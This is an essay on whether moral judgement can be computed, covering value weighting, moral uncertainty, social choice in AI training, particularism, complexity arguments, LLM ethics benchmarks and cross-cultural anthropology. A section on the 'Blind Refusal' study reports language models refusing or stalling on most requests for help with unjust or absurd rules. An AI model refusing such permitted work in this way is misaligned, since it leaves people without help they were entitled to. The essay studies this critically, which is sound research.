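A kidney donor might have to choose between giving to their sister, who would live ten years longer, and starting a chain of exchanges that would give three strangers 30 more years in total. The donor may think that neither choice is better. The choices don't seem exactly equal either, because if they were, one extra month for one of the strangers would make the chain better, which is hard to believe. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calls options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally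 good. Ruth Chang argues that we can still compare such options, and that besides better, worse and equal there is a fourth relation, "on a par", that describes them.

A weighted sum cannot represent either view. Every possible weight makes one choice better or the two exactly equal, and Raz and Chang deny that either is the case. If a year of the sister's life counts three times as much as a stranger's, the two choices score 30 each, and the extra month decides between them. A weight of 3.1 favors the sister, and 2.9 favors the strangers. Researchers could survey thousands of donors and estimate the weight to two decimal places, but they would already have assumed that the choices can be measured on a common scale.

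Defenders of weights can reply that people do make such choices, so they must be trading the values off somehow. But people may pick one of two options without thinking it better. Some philosophers, including John Broome, argue that "better than" is merely vague. Others argue that there is an exact answer we cannot detect. The debate is open, and a designer who assigns weights takes a side in it, at least for practical purposes.

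The same problem affects attempts to add morality to a machine's other goals. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to maximise a numerical reward, and engineers can give it extra reward for good behaviour. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, point out that goodness comes in degrees and has a neutral point, while an act is simply right or wrong. If an engineer represents the wrongness of killing as a penalty of 1,000 points, a program could outweigh it by earning 1,001 points for faster deliveries. A strict prohibition would avoid that, but the engineer would have to decide what to prohibit.

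One way to avoid a common scale is to rank the options separately by each value and then count the rankings like votes. Conitzer and colleagues suggest something similar, treating ethical principles as the voters. This can bring back the cycle if ranking three patients by waiting time, years of life and severity of illness gives the same pattern as the three groups' rankings of the policies. Arrow's theorem may not apply directly, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susan Hurley observed that a moral value allows only one ranking of given options, whereas a person could rank them differently, so a rule for combining values doesn't have to handle every possible ranking. Even so, giving each value one vote treats the values as equally important, and splitting "health" into two values would give it two votes.

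Consistent decisions are not evidence of a common scale either. Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024), in *Right vs. Right*, gave language models dilemmas between pairs of values. Where a model's answer did not depend on the wording, it chose truth over loyalty 93% of the time on average. Those models are now old, but a newer one that chose truth every time might also be following a fixed order of priority, without a common scale.

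A program can rule out some options without assigning weights to the competing claims. If one exchange gives the strangers 30 years and another gives them 25, with everything else equal, the program can discard the second regardless of how much the sister's claim counts. This may leave a short list of options, each better than the others in some respect, and a person has to choose among them.

### Uncertainty between moral theories

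A designer may also be unsure which moral theory is correct. Suppose a car can swerve and kill one bystander to save five other people. The designer has 40% confidence in utilitarianism, which favours swerving, and 60% confidence in a theory of strict duties, which forbids it. One proposal is to treat this like any other uncertainty and choose the act with the highest expected value:

expected value = (probability of theory 1 × value under theory 1) + (probability of theory 2 × value under theory 2)

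Swerving is better than staying on course by four lives under utilitarianism, and worse by an amount k under the theory of duties. The expected value of swerving is then 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × k relative to staying on course. The car should swerve if k is 2, which gives +0.4, but not if k is 3, which gives −0.2.

Neither theory specifies k. Utilitarianism measures stakes in well-being, while the theory of duties may forbid killing without measuring how wrong it is. This problem of comparing stakes across theories resembles Arrow's doubt about comparing strengths of preference across people. It matters because a theory with very high stakes can determine the choice even if the designer has very little confidence in it. For example, 1% confidence in a theory under which swerving is 1,000 units worse outweighs 99% confidence in one under which it is four units better.

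In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend using expected value when the theories' stakes are comparable. When the stakes aren't comparable, they suggest rescaling the theories so that each one's values vary by the same amount, or using a Borda count if a theory only ranks the options. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman instead defend following the theory one finds most credible, which here means not swerving.

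These are sensible ways to act when the theories disagree, but each relies on a further premise. Rescaling assumes that a theory's influence should be proportional to our confidence in it, even if the case is trivial under one theory and a catastrophe under another. Following the most credible theory ignores how much is at stake if it is wrong. Someone could also be uncertain which method to use, and averaging over the methods would raise the same problem.

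### What social choice theory can do

The mathematics can still be useful. Social choice theory is the study of rules for combining people's preferences or judgements. Conitzer and colleagues argue that AI developers should use it because they already combine preferences, often without noticing.

Companies train language models partly by having people compare pairs of answers and fitting a score to their choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the standard method ranks answers exactly as the Borda count voting rule would. It therefore favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, which critics say leads to blandness. If engineers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice, the method becomes a different voting rule, which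 counts how many other answers each answer beats. Choosing whether to take this seemingly technical step therefore also means choosing whether strong minorities count.

The theory can also give reasons to reject a procedure. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options, its supporters split 26% to 26% and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. Hardly anyone would defend that result. The Borda count is also sensitive to near-duplicates, which is especially worrying for language models because they can produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues treat resistance to such duplicates as a basic test for methods that learn from comparisons.

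Similar reasoning helps with dishonest answers. Suppose three people rate an option 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. The average is 5, but the person who gave it a 3 can lower the average to 4 by reporting a 0. The median is 6 either way. Anyone who wants honest ratings has a reason to prefer the median, though using it also means the unhappy person's rating has no effect on the result.

Finally, the theory can help people to compromise. There is some evidence that discussion brings people's preferences closer to the orderly pattern that Black studied, in which majority voting works, even when they still disagree. A system can also present several answers reflecting different views, or different communities can use different systems. These options are often better than forcing a single answer on everybody, but they help less when only one patient can have a kidney or when cars share a road.

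### Procedure, electorate and vetoes

People still have to decide what may not be put to a vote. A kidney program could save more lives if it could take kidneys from unwilling donors, but most people think donors have a veto, even if fewer lives are saved. But vetoes can conflict with other principles. In Sen's example, there is only one copy of a shocking novel. A prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let a broad-minded neighbour enjoy it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it than have nobody read it.

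If each person decides about their own reading, "nobody reads it" beats "the prude reads it", and "the neighbour reads it" beats "nobody reads it". But both people prefer "the prude reads it" to "the neighbour reads it", so the result is another cycle. Avoiding it requires limiting either the right to decide for oneself or the principle that unanimous preferences should win.

The choice of voters can be just as decisive. Without the two of the 23 people who ranked C first and B second, the Borda count gives B 22 points, C 21 and A 20, so B wins instead of C. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing participants as citizens' assemblies do, so that they represent everyone affected. They also ask whether some people's answers should count for more, for example because those people have more experience. A vote cannot settle this, for the reason Baum gave about who gets to vote.

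The voters also cannot always settle which procedure to use by voting on it. Suppose the 23 voters must choose between the Borda count, the instant run-off and ranked pairs, and care only about which option wins. The Borda count elects C, the instant run-off elects A and ranked pairs elects B, so each voter will rank the three rules in the same order as the options they elect. Whichever of the three rules they use for this vote will win it. Someone with the standing to do so therefore has to choose the rule for this vote, and in this case that choice also decides which option wins.

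## Can moral judgement be put into an algorithm, and what have language models changed?

An aggregation rule needs judgements to combine, and some philosophers doubt that even one person's moral judgement can be turned into a procedure. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell argued that no set of rules could capture what a virtuous person knows. However carefully the rules were drawn up, applying them mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. McDowell took the idea from Aristotle, who thought that general statements about how to act are true only for the most part.

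### Reasons that change direction

Jonathan Dancy developed this into moral particularism. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he argues that moral judgement doesn't depend on principles, because a feature that counts for an act in one case can count against it in another. For example, the amusement a joke will cause is usually a reason to tell it, but if the joke humiliates somebody in the room, the audience's amusement makes telling it worse.

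A model that gives amusement a fixed weight will get one of these cases wrong. Generalists, who believe that morality does rest on principles, can reply that the model only needs another term:

V = 2a − 5ah

Here a is 1 if the joke amuses the audience, h is 1 if it humiliates someone, and the weights are invented. Amusement now adds 2 to the value of telling a harmless joke and subtracts 3 from the value of telling a humiliating one. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue similarly in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that a principle can state the conditions under which a feature counts, so a feature that counts for one act and against another doesn't refute principles.

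Particularists answer that the conditions have exceptions too. If the target is a comedian who agreed to be mocked, or a tyrant who rules through fear, the amusement may count in favour again. Programmers can add each exception to the formula, but if there is always another one, no finite formula will be complete.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith objected in 2000 that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. This is hard to explain unless right acts share some pattern. Some generalists add that features we name with words that both describe and evaluate, such as cruelty, always count in the same direction, either for or against an act.

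The argument from learning is persuasive, but it shows only that a pattern exists. People may still be unable to write it down, just as most of us can recognise a friend's face without being able to state the rule we use. Particularism is therefore a better objection to handwritten rules than to algorithms in general.

In *Limitations of Computational Morality*, Richter (2026) illustrates a problem with handwritten rules using a moral reasoning system that Limarga and colleagues built in 2020. New evidence could overturn the system's earlier conclusions, so a duty could override an argument from good consequences. But the programmers had decided in advance that duties take priority, and the system could not evaluate that decision. Richter also notes that the dispute between principles and practical wisdom can become a caricature. Applying principles requires practical wisdom, but even people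 who have it need some theory to criticise principles.

### Are moral problems too hard to compute?

Other arguments against moral machines come from mathematics. In *On the computational complexity of ethics*, Jakob Stenseke (2024) examined problems posed by consequentialism, deontology (theories of duty) and virtue ethics, and found that most quickly become too hard to solve exactly.

Suppose a hospital faces 60 yes-or-no decisions that affect each other, and wants the combination with the best consequences. There are 2⁶⁰ combinations, or more than a billion billion. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need over 36 years. With ten more decisions, it would need about 37,000 years. Better methods can often avoid checking every combination, but for many problems of this kind, computer scientists expect that no method will be fast in every case.

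If this ruled out moral judgement by machines, it would also rule it out for people, since nobody can compare a billion billion plans in their head. Stenseke accepts that computational limits constrain human minds too. People use shortcuts and settle for answers that are good enough, and machines can do the same.

The worst cases may also be rare in practice. In 2007 David Abraham, Avrim Blum and Tuomas Sandholm proved that finding the largest number of transplants in a kidney exchange is hard in this sense if each cycle of swaps can include up to three pairs. They also presented a program that solved the problem for simulated pools of 10,000 patients. Complexity is a good reason not to expect a machine to find the best possible act every time, but few people have demanded that of a good moral judge.

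### The halting problem

Massimo Passamonti makes a more ambitious claim in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024), based on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose such a program, H, exists. Someone could then write a program D that takes any program's code and uses H to predict whether that program would stop when run on its own code. D runs forever if H predicts that the program would stop, and stops if H predicts that it would run forever. When run on its own code, D would stop if and only if it did not stop. This is impossible, so H cannot exist.

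Passamonti applies this to machines that infer their moral principles from experience. Such a machine might keep reasoning without ever reaching a decision, and nobody could predict this with certainty. Passamonti gives the example of a military drone that may fail to choose between its possible actions, and uses it to argue that the drone is not a moral agent.

But Turing's theorem only rules out a method that works for every possible program. It is easy to write a program that is certain to stop. An engineer could give the drone ten seconds to reason and make it return to base if it has not decided by then. Language models normally stop too, because their operators limit the length of their answers.

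The argument also gives no clear reason to treat people differently from machines. If human reasoning is a kind of computation, the theorem applies to it too, and people would not be moral agents either. If it isn't, that is the important difference between people and machines, and the halting problem doesn't establish it.

A related result with more practical importance comes from *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), in which Melo and colleagues explain that no general procedure can verify whether an arbitrary AI model always behaves as intended. We have no procedure for proving that a given person will always behave well either. Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems from operations already proved safe.

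### Moral reasoning without written principles

Language models have made these arguments seem less urgent. Engineers train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, then adjust it using feedback on its answers. Some companies also train models on guiding principles written in ordinary language, but the models do not derive their verdicts from these principles step by step.

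Language models learn from cases rather than from a code, much as particularists think people do. But a language model is still an algorithm with a finite number of parameters. If one ever judged every case as well as a wise person would, moral judgement would have been put into a finite procedure. McDowell could reply that nobody could read that procedure as a set of principles, or that it would eventually fail on some case.

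The philosopher Seth Lazar mostly considered machine ethics a waste of time until about 2022. By July 2026, he had concluded in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that language models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human.

A good record of verdicts is not enough to show that a language model is morally competent. Moral competence means giving appropriate answers because of the morally relevant considerations, and a model could give the same answers by imitation. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 evaluations of language models' ethics published between 2020 and 2025. They found that 52 compared the models' verdicts with a supposedly correct answer, and only ten assessed whether the verdicts were reasonable. Nearly all the evaluations used cases whose writers had already picked out the morally relevant considerations.

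### Recognising what matters

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when nobody picks out the relevant features in advance. Six language models and a group of lay people answered the same questions about 12 short cases: which features matter morally, how much each matters, why, what conclusion follows, and what other information would help. Nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers, without being told which came from a machine, and chose the better one on each question.

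On cases taken from earlier studies, no model did significantly worse than the lay people on any question. GPT-4o had the largest advantage in identifying relevant features. Its estimated score implies that people would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time. The comparison was demanding because the researchers had chosen the best of four to six human answers for each case.

Kilov and colleagues then wrote new cases that included irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. Three of the six models now did worse than lay people at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst; its score implies that people would prefer the human answer about 59% of the time. Professional philosophers also took part in this experiment and did no better than the lay people on any question. Philosophical training may not help with such cases, or untrained readers may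 not notice when it does.

Those models are now old, and Lazar describes a larger follow-up with 1,000 cases. The researchers added irrelevant details, unrelated conversation or deliberate distractions to the cases. The newer models identified largely the same features with and without these additions, although they badly disrupted a very small model's answers. Lazar concludes that this problem is basically solved for written cases, but accepts that the test may be too easy.

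Written cases also give the model details that people in real situations have to notice for themselves. A nurse on a busy ward, for example, has to notice that a patient is frightened. Lazar's group has begun testing models on 190 video clips, but it has no human results for comparison and draws no firm conclusion yet.

### How a score of about 70% became 89%

To test the rest of the reasoning, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, asked 53 people trained in moral philosophy to write marking criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In some dilemmas, the model advises a person, such as someone wondering whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. In others, the model has to act, for example as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each criterion has a weight between −3 and +3, and another language model judges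 whether a response meets it.

The researchers first applied the criteria to the models' intermediate reasoning. On average, the models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations logically. Their scores barely correlated with their results in mathematics or programming. In a separate set of 150 cases, models averaged about 65% when told to reason as utilitarians or Kantians and 58% when told to reason as virtue ethicists.

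In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the test understates what models can do. The philosophers had written lists of criteria while the models had written free analyses, so Zhu and Lazar asked models to write criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, following the same instructions. They then measured how much of the philosophers' criteria the models' criteria covered, giving more credit for more important points.

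| Model | Score for a free analysis | Share of the philosophers' criteria covered by the model's list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The 89% figure therefore means that Claude's lists included most of what the philosophers thought a good analysis should contain. It does not measure moral judgement. The last two models in the table are small and much weaker, yet they covered nearly as much. Listing considerations seems much easier than weighing them. Almost any list for a medical dilemma could mention consent, harm and fairness, but it is harder to decide what to do when they conflict.

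Zhu and Lazar also criticised some of the philosophers' criteria for combining two points or requiring a response to make a point in a particular way, although the instructions called for criteria that most good answers would meet. One language model proposed more general wording, a second reviewed it, and together they changed 44% of the criteria. The average score for free analyses then rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

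This supports the complaint about the marking scheme, but it is weaker evidence that the models reason well, because more general criteria are easier to meet. Under the new wording, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored almost as high (89.0%) as Claude Opus 4.6 (90.2%), so the test probably no longer measures the hardest parts of moral reasoning.

A small experiment by Chiu and colleagues helps interpret the original scores. They had experts write high-quality analyses of 30 dilemmas, at about 500 words each. These analyses averaged only 53–55% under the same kind of marking. Longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so this doesn't show that the models outperformed the experts, but it suggests that 70% is a respectable score.

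### Coherence from one case to the next

A model can reason well about each case and still give answers that are inconsistent with each other. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences stay consistent when one option improves. Suppose, in an invented example, that a model prefers giving a village a part-time nurse to reopening a museum. If the village were offered a full-time doctor instead, the model should still prefer that to reopening the museum.

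The researchers took 100 statements from an earlier study and had a language model write three less desirable and three more desirable versions of each. The models being tested chose between each of the seven versions and 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed a comparison if its chance of choosing the statement never fell as the statement improved. GPT-5.4 passed 41% of the time without extended reasoning and 59% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 74% with reasoning. Lazar puts the best models overall at 70% to 80%, compared with 10% for a model trained only to predict text.

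When the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time, according to Lazar. But some of them also chose the doctor over the nurse, the nurse over the museum, and the museum over the doctor.

The test is strict, since a single small dip counts as a failure. If each of the six steps between versions had an independent 5% chance of a dip, only 74% of the comparisons would pass (0.95⁶). No human results are available for comparison, and people also contradicted themselves in the kidney surveys. But incoherence matters more in a system that advises millions of people, because a good answer to one question may not predict how it will answer the next.

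### Rules that do not deserve obedience

Recognising a moral reason doesn't always affect what a model does. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, had a language model write 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule. In most of them, the rule was unjust or absurd, came from a body with no right to impose it, or had an obvious exception. One kind of case involves a housing policy that discriminates against families. The rest were controls, in which the rule was fair and a model should refuse.

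Across 18 model versions, the models helped with 24.6% of the requests about bad rules and 4.2% of the requests about fair ones. They refused or gave no usable help with the other 75.4% of requests about bad rules, though they discussed whether the rule deserved obedience in 56.5% of these cases. The 56.5% figure is probably too high, because human reviewers found that the model used to classify the responses was too quick to count them as discussing this. Even when requests involved no potentially dangerous information, the models failed to help 59.6% of the time.

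Being more willing to help did not mean having better judgement. Grok 4 helped with 58% of the requests about bad rules, but also with a third of those about fair ones. Versions of GPT-5.4 helped with no more than 11% of the requests about bad rules. Gemini and Claude were better at telling bad rules from fair ones, though still not good at it.

Pattison and colleagues treat these refusals as failures of moral reasoning, and they excluded cases where a reasonable person might defend the rule. But a model has only the user's account. A company might also decide that its product should not judge which rules people may break, even if the product could do so well. Some refusals may therefore reflect a policy about who should judge, not poor moral reasoning. Lazar likewise blames the models' training more than their capabilities, which suggests that different training could change the results.

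### Imitation or understanding?

Julia Haas and colleagues argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that existing tests cannot establish moral competence. Joshua May, a co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026) that a model's training data may have included most published moral dilemmas, along with what experts wrote about them. The model can then give an expert's answer without understanding it. Haas and colleagues therefore recommend testing models on new cases that superficially resemble familiar ones, but that a model would answer incorrectly if it only imitated the answers to those familiar cases.

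It also recommends changing one detail of a case at a time. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but most people think it is fine if the lie protects a surprise party, so a competent judge should take the party into account. The judge should ignore whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday, because that makes no moral difference. May and colleagues call the first part of this problem moral multidimensionality, because many details can matter and their importance depends on the context.

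Models do not pass such tests reliably. Some have given opposite answers to the open-ended and multiple-choice versions of the same question. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and colleagues (2026) in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. Lazar's group found that distractions hardly affected which features models identified, so something else may influence a model's verdict even when it identifies the right features.

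People do this too, and we don't conclude that they are incapable of moral judgement. We also usually attribute understanding to people based on how they handle new cases and changed details. If a model handled these as well as a thoughtful person does, it would be hard to insist that it was only imitating. May doesn't think current models are competent, but thinks future ones might be.

The paper's third problem is pluralism. Moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life, and tests written mostly by Western experts may miss this variation. Better tests can record more of it, but they can't show which norms a model used around the world should follow.

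### Sharing values and applying principles

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most tests measure whether a model shares people's values, while few measure whether it can apply a moral principle. They define the first task as predicting

P(j | q, π)

which is the probability that members of a population π will give judgement j on a moral question q. The other task is to take a moral theory T, reach a judgement on q, and derive it validly from T's principles and the relevant features of the case.

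A model could be good at predicting public opinion and bad at applying a moral theory, or the reverse. For example, it might predict exactly how many Americans would push someone off a footbridge to stop a trolley, but be unable to work out what Kant's theory implies. Finding that a model's answers take harm into account also tells us little about which moral theory they follow. A utilitarian would add up the harm to everyone, a Kantian would refuse to use a person merely as a means, and a virtue ethicist would ask what a compassionate person would do.

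This is a good objection to tests based on questionnaires. It applies less to *MoReBench*, which includes cases that test particular theories. Kierans and colleagues reply that without an agreed statement of what each theory requires, a low score could mean that the model either misunderstood the theory or misapplied it.

An agreed statement would make the tests easier to interpret and compare, but it would not show which theory to apply. If McDowell is right, tests based on it would also be poor tests of moral judgement, because a wise person who never derives verdicts from a theory would fail them, and so might a language model that judges equally well.

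### Does a machine need a metaethics?

Richter argues that computational ethics, including the programme of Awad and colleagues, lacks a foundation in metaethics. Its researchers try to build moral expertise into machines without first explaining what moral expertise is, whether there are moral truths for an expert to know, or how knowing that an act is wrong differs from understanding why. Training can reinforce whatever behaviour engineers reward, but it doesn't show that they were right to reward it.

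Richter cites research showing that newer versions of ChatGPT tend to give utilitarian answers to dilemmas. A person who asks for advice may not realise that the answer depends on a contested theory. For example, a utilitarian might approve of a health service saving money by refusing expensive treatments to elderly people, if the money did more good elsewhere. Someone who believes in equal respect for people of every age would object.

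Richter is right that developers should make such assumptions explicit. But it doesn't follow that a machine needs a complete metaethical theory before it can reason well. Most good nurses and judges have never settled whether moral truths are objective, and philosophers who have thought about it for decades still disagree.

Snoswell and colleagues try to avoid the problem by asking whether a verdict is reasonable rather than true. Lazar, following Rawls, counts an answer as reasonable if it is well argued and falls within a socially acceptable range. This is a sensible standard for testing, but somebody has to set the range. Lazar acknowledges that the range would include some unattractive views, such as a thoroughgoing libertarianism built on selfish non-interference. Society can tolerate such views in an ordinary person, but Lazar doubts that the same standard is good enough for a very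 powerful machine.

### What good moral reasoning would leave open

Language models can now pick out the morally important features of an unfamiliar story about as well as people can. In 2020 it was reasonable to doubt that a computer ever would. Models are still weak at making coherent judgements and at acting on them, but extended reasoning has improved coherence, and no theorem rules out further progress. The newest models in these tests date from the first half of 2026, so current ones may well do better.

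Even if a future model reasons so well about a moral question that no philosopher can find a mistake, the quality of its reasoning may not determine which recommendation to follow. Chiu and colleagues had experts argue for opposite conclusions about the same dilemmas, and the two sets of analyses scored 53% and 55%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers wanted this result and designed the criteria to reward good reasoning whichever conclusion it supported. Suppose a hospital asks a model whether a kidney should go to a 30-year-old who would gain more years of life or a 60-year-old who has waited longer. The model could get a perfect score on such criteria and recommend either patient.

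The model could also produce an argument for a value premise, such as the premise that a long wait creates a claim that extra years of life cannot override. The argument might be better than any human philosopher's, and people might be wise to change their minds. But the premise would rest on that argument, which others could still reasonably reject, and not on the model's record of reasoning well. If an equally capable model produced an argument for the opposite premise, the models' test scores would not show which premise was right.

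Good reasoning also wouldn't settle who may act on the answer. The patient who doesn't get the kidney can accept that the model's reasoning was good and still ask who gave it the right to decide. Similarly, a model might give a living donor excellent advice about whether to help a sister or three strangers, but the kidney belongs to the donor, and only the donor can consent to give it away.

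## What does anthropology show that models of moral judgement leave out?

Most of the people whose judgements computational ethics uses as data live in a few rich countries. For example, Keswani and colleagues interviewed Americans about allocating kidneys, and Chan and colleagues surveyed UK residents about allocating ventilators. Anthropologists, who study how people live in different societies, often by staying with them for a year or more, doubt that such samples can represent humanity. Many also doubt that verdicts on written cases reveal much about anyone's ethics.

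### The sampling problem

In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) criticised behavioural scientists for drawing participants almost entirely from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies and publishing the results as facts about people in general. In leading psychology journals between 2003 and 2007, 96% of participants came from Western industrialised countries, which had about 12% of the world's population.

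Even vision, which computational ethics takes as its model, varies more than such samples suggest. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer than the other. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, whereas the illusion hardly affected San foragers in the Kalahari.

A narrow sample does little harm if a model only has to predict Americans, but if its builders present it as a model of human judgement, it may mispredict everyone else, and researchers may then treat other people's answers as mistakes. Something similar happened with the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops through stages ending in abstract principles. People in collectivist cultures more often argue from convention, so they scored lower. Kohlberg attributed this to a way of life that held back their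 moral development. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* presents the alternative explanation that Kohlberg had put a Western style of argument at the top of his scale.

### Intention in ten societies

Psychologists had good evidence that people judge deliberate harm more harshly than accidents, but nearly all of it came from large industrialised societies. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, therefore presented the same stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of foragers, herders or farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine. In each story, someone hit a person, poisoned a well, stole a bag or broke a food taboo, with or without some intention or motive. Participants used five-point scales to rate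 how bad the act was, whether the person who did it deserved punishment and how it would affect that person's reputation.

Overall, intention multiplied the odds of a more severe rating by about five. If half of people called an accidental act at least "bad", about 83% (odds of five to one) would say the same of that act done on purpose. The factor was 20 for theft, seven for poisoning and only 1.5 for the food taboo.

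Intention affected moral judgements most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It had no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Participants considered poisoning a well the most harmful act. Whether the poisoning was intentional made a large difference to judgements in Los Angeles, but little or none among the Himba, the Yasawans and the Hadza of Tanzania.

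In a second set of stories, a man hit someone for different reasons. People in nearly every society largely excused him if he was defending himself or had to get past the other person to put out a fire. An honest mistake or insanity was a strong excuse in Los Angeles but no excuse on Yasawa. Barrett and colleagues conclude that people everywhere consider reasons in some cases, but that societies differ in which reasons count and for which acts.

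### The same story may not be the same case

In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that "bad person" and "on purpose" mean nearly the same thing in ten societies. The Yasawans gave all four acts equally mild ratings, perhaps because they thought it polite to point to the middle of the scale. The theft they judged also took place among strangers, but nearly everyone on Yasawa knows everyone else, and villagers find it more acceptable to steal from tourist resorts than from each other.

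Clark Barrett replied that researchers must choose between comparable data from many places and a deep understanding of a few. He granted that some or even all of the variation might come from how people interpreted the stories. But the suspicion about the Yasawans looks too strong, since they did rate hitting someone in self-defence more leniently.

In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) give an example of how interpretation could matter. People who depend on scarce water may consider it reckless to put anything into a well. They would then condemn the "accidental" poisoner for carelessness, and people in Los Angeles might do the same if they saw the danger in the same way. A model fitted only to the ratings would assign no weight to intention for the people who depend on scarce water, and could mispredict their judgements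 in cases unrelated to water.

Anthropology also shows that intention can matter in one part of a society's morality and not in another. In many regions of Madagascar, people believe that incest causes failed crops and the deaths of children, whether or not the couple knew they were related. They regard the couple's intentions as irrelevant. Yet the same adults distinguish carefully between breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident and breaking it on purpose. Americans similarly ignore a driver's intentions when judging a speeding offence.

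Barrett and Saxe infer that judgements vary more with context than with culture. They rely partly on a statistic that measures how bad each of the ten societies considers each act, intended or not. But the weight people gave to intention varied about as much between societies (variance 0.26) as between acts (0.25), so culture and context may matter about equally.

Other details that a short story leaves out can change the verdict. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that people tend to condemn a wrong less if it happened long ago or far away, or if local authorities approve of it.

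### What people seem to share

Some patterns in moral judgement appear in many countries. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 people's answers to three trolley problems. On average across countries, 81% would divert the trolley from five people towards one, 72% would do so if the one person's body were needed to stop it, and 51% would push someone off a footbridge to stop it. The order was the same in every country, but people in some countries accepted all three sacrifices much more readily than people in others.

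People were more likely to accept a sacrifice in countries where it is easy to make new friends, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.67. The researchers suggest that accepting a sacrifice makes a person look untrustworthy, which does more harm where friends are hard to replace. *Small-scale utilitarianism* fits this explanation less well. It reports high acceptance in a farming population in Nicaragua, and people in such small societies mostly deal with others they know well. The 42-country sample was also far from representative. Of the visitors who described themselves, 75% were men and 73% had been to college.

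*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) draws its evidence from anthropologists' records of 60 societies rather than from internet users. Curry and his colleagues reviewed 3,460 paragraphs for moral comments on seven kinds of cooperation. Of the 962 comments they found, 961 were favourable. The exception was a remark that the Chuuk of Micronesia admired people who stole openly, because doing so showed they were not afraid.

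| Behaviour | Societies with a favourable comment | An example of what counted |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 90% | Not trespassing |
| Helping family | 78% | Avenging a relative's death |
| Helping one's group | 73% | Going to war to defend it |
| Reciprocating | 72% | Seeking revenge for an injury |
| Respecting superiors | 58% | Obeying those of higher rank |
| Being brave | 53% | Withstanding pain |
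| Dividing disputed resources | 15% | Sharing spoils equally |

The records may not mention the subject, so the low figures do not show that other societies disapproved. The near-unanimity is also less surprising than it looks, because a mere mention of "family loyalty" counted as approval, and loyalty and bravery are thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. If an ethnographer or their hosts had disapproved of the same conduct, the ethnographer might have called it nepotism or recklessness.

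In their study of 60 societies, Curry and colleagues could record only whether a value was present. Their impression was that societies ranked the values differently, with some putting family before the wider group and others putting it after. A kidney donor choosing between a sister and three strangers could learn from the findings that helping either is considered good, but not which to help.

### Ethics without a verdict

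All three studies look for judgements about acts. James Laidlaw writes in the *Introduction* (2023) to a handbook on the anthropology of ethics that anthropologists in the field generally agree on only two points, one of which is that the modern West's idea of "morality" is inadequate for describing ethical life. Michael Lambek argues in *Ordinary Ethics* (2010) that ethics is mostly tacit, and that people express it in how they speak, keep promises and carry out their roles. Laidlaw, drawing on Michel Foucault, studies how people try to make themselves into a certain kind of person.

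Saba Mahmood's *Politics of Piety* (2005), for example, describes women who attended mosque lessons in Cairo in the 1990s. The women considered shyness a virtue, but some were outspoken by nature. One had worried that acting shy without feeling it would be hypocritical, but she came to believe she should do it anyway, because repeated acts would create the feeling. Another said that a woman may be embarrassed by the veil when she first wears it, but in time feels uncomfortable without it.

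If a researcher had asked either woman, before and after this change, whether a woman should be modest, she would have said yes both times. A model of moral judgement fitted to her answers would show no change, although by her own standards she had done years of ethical work.

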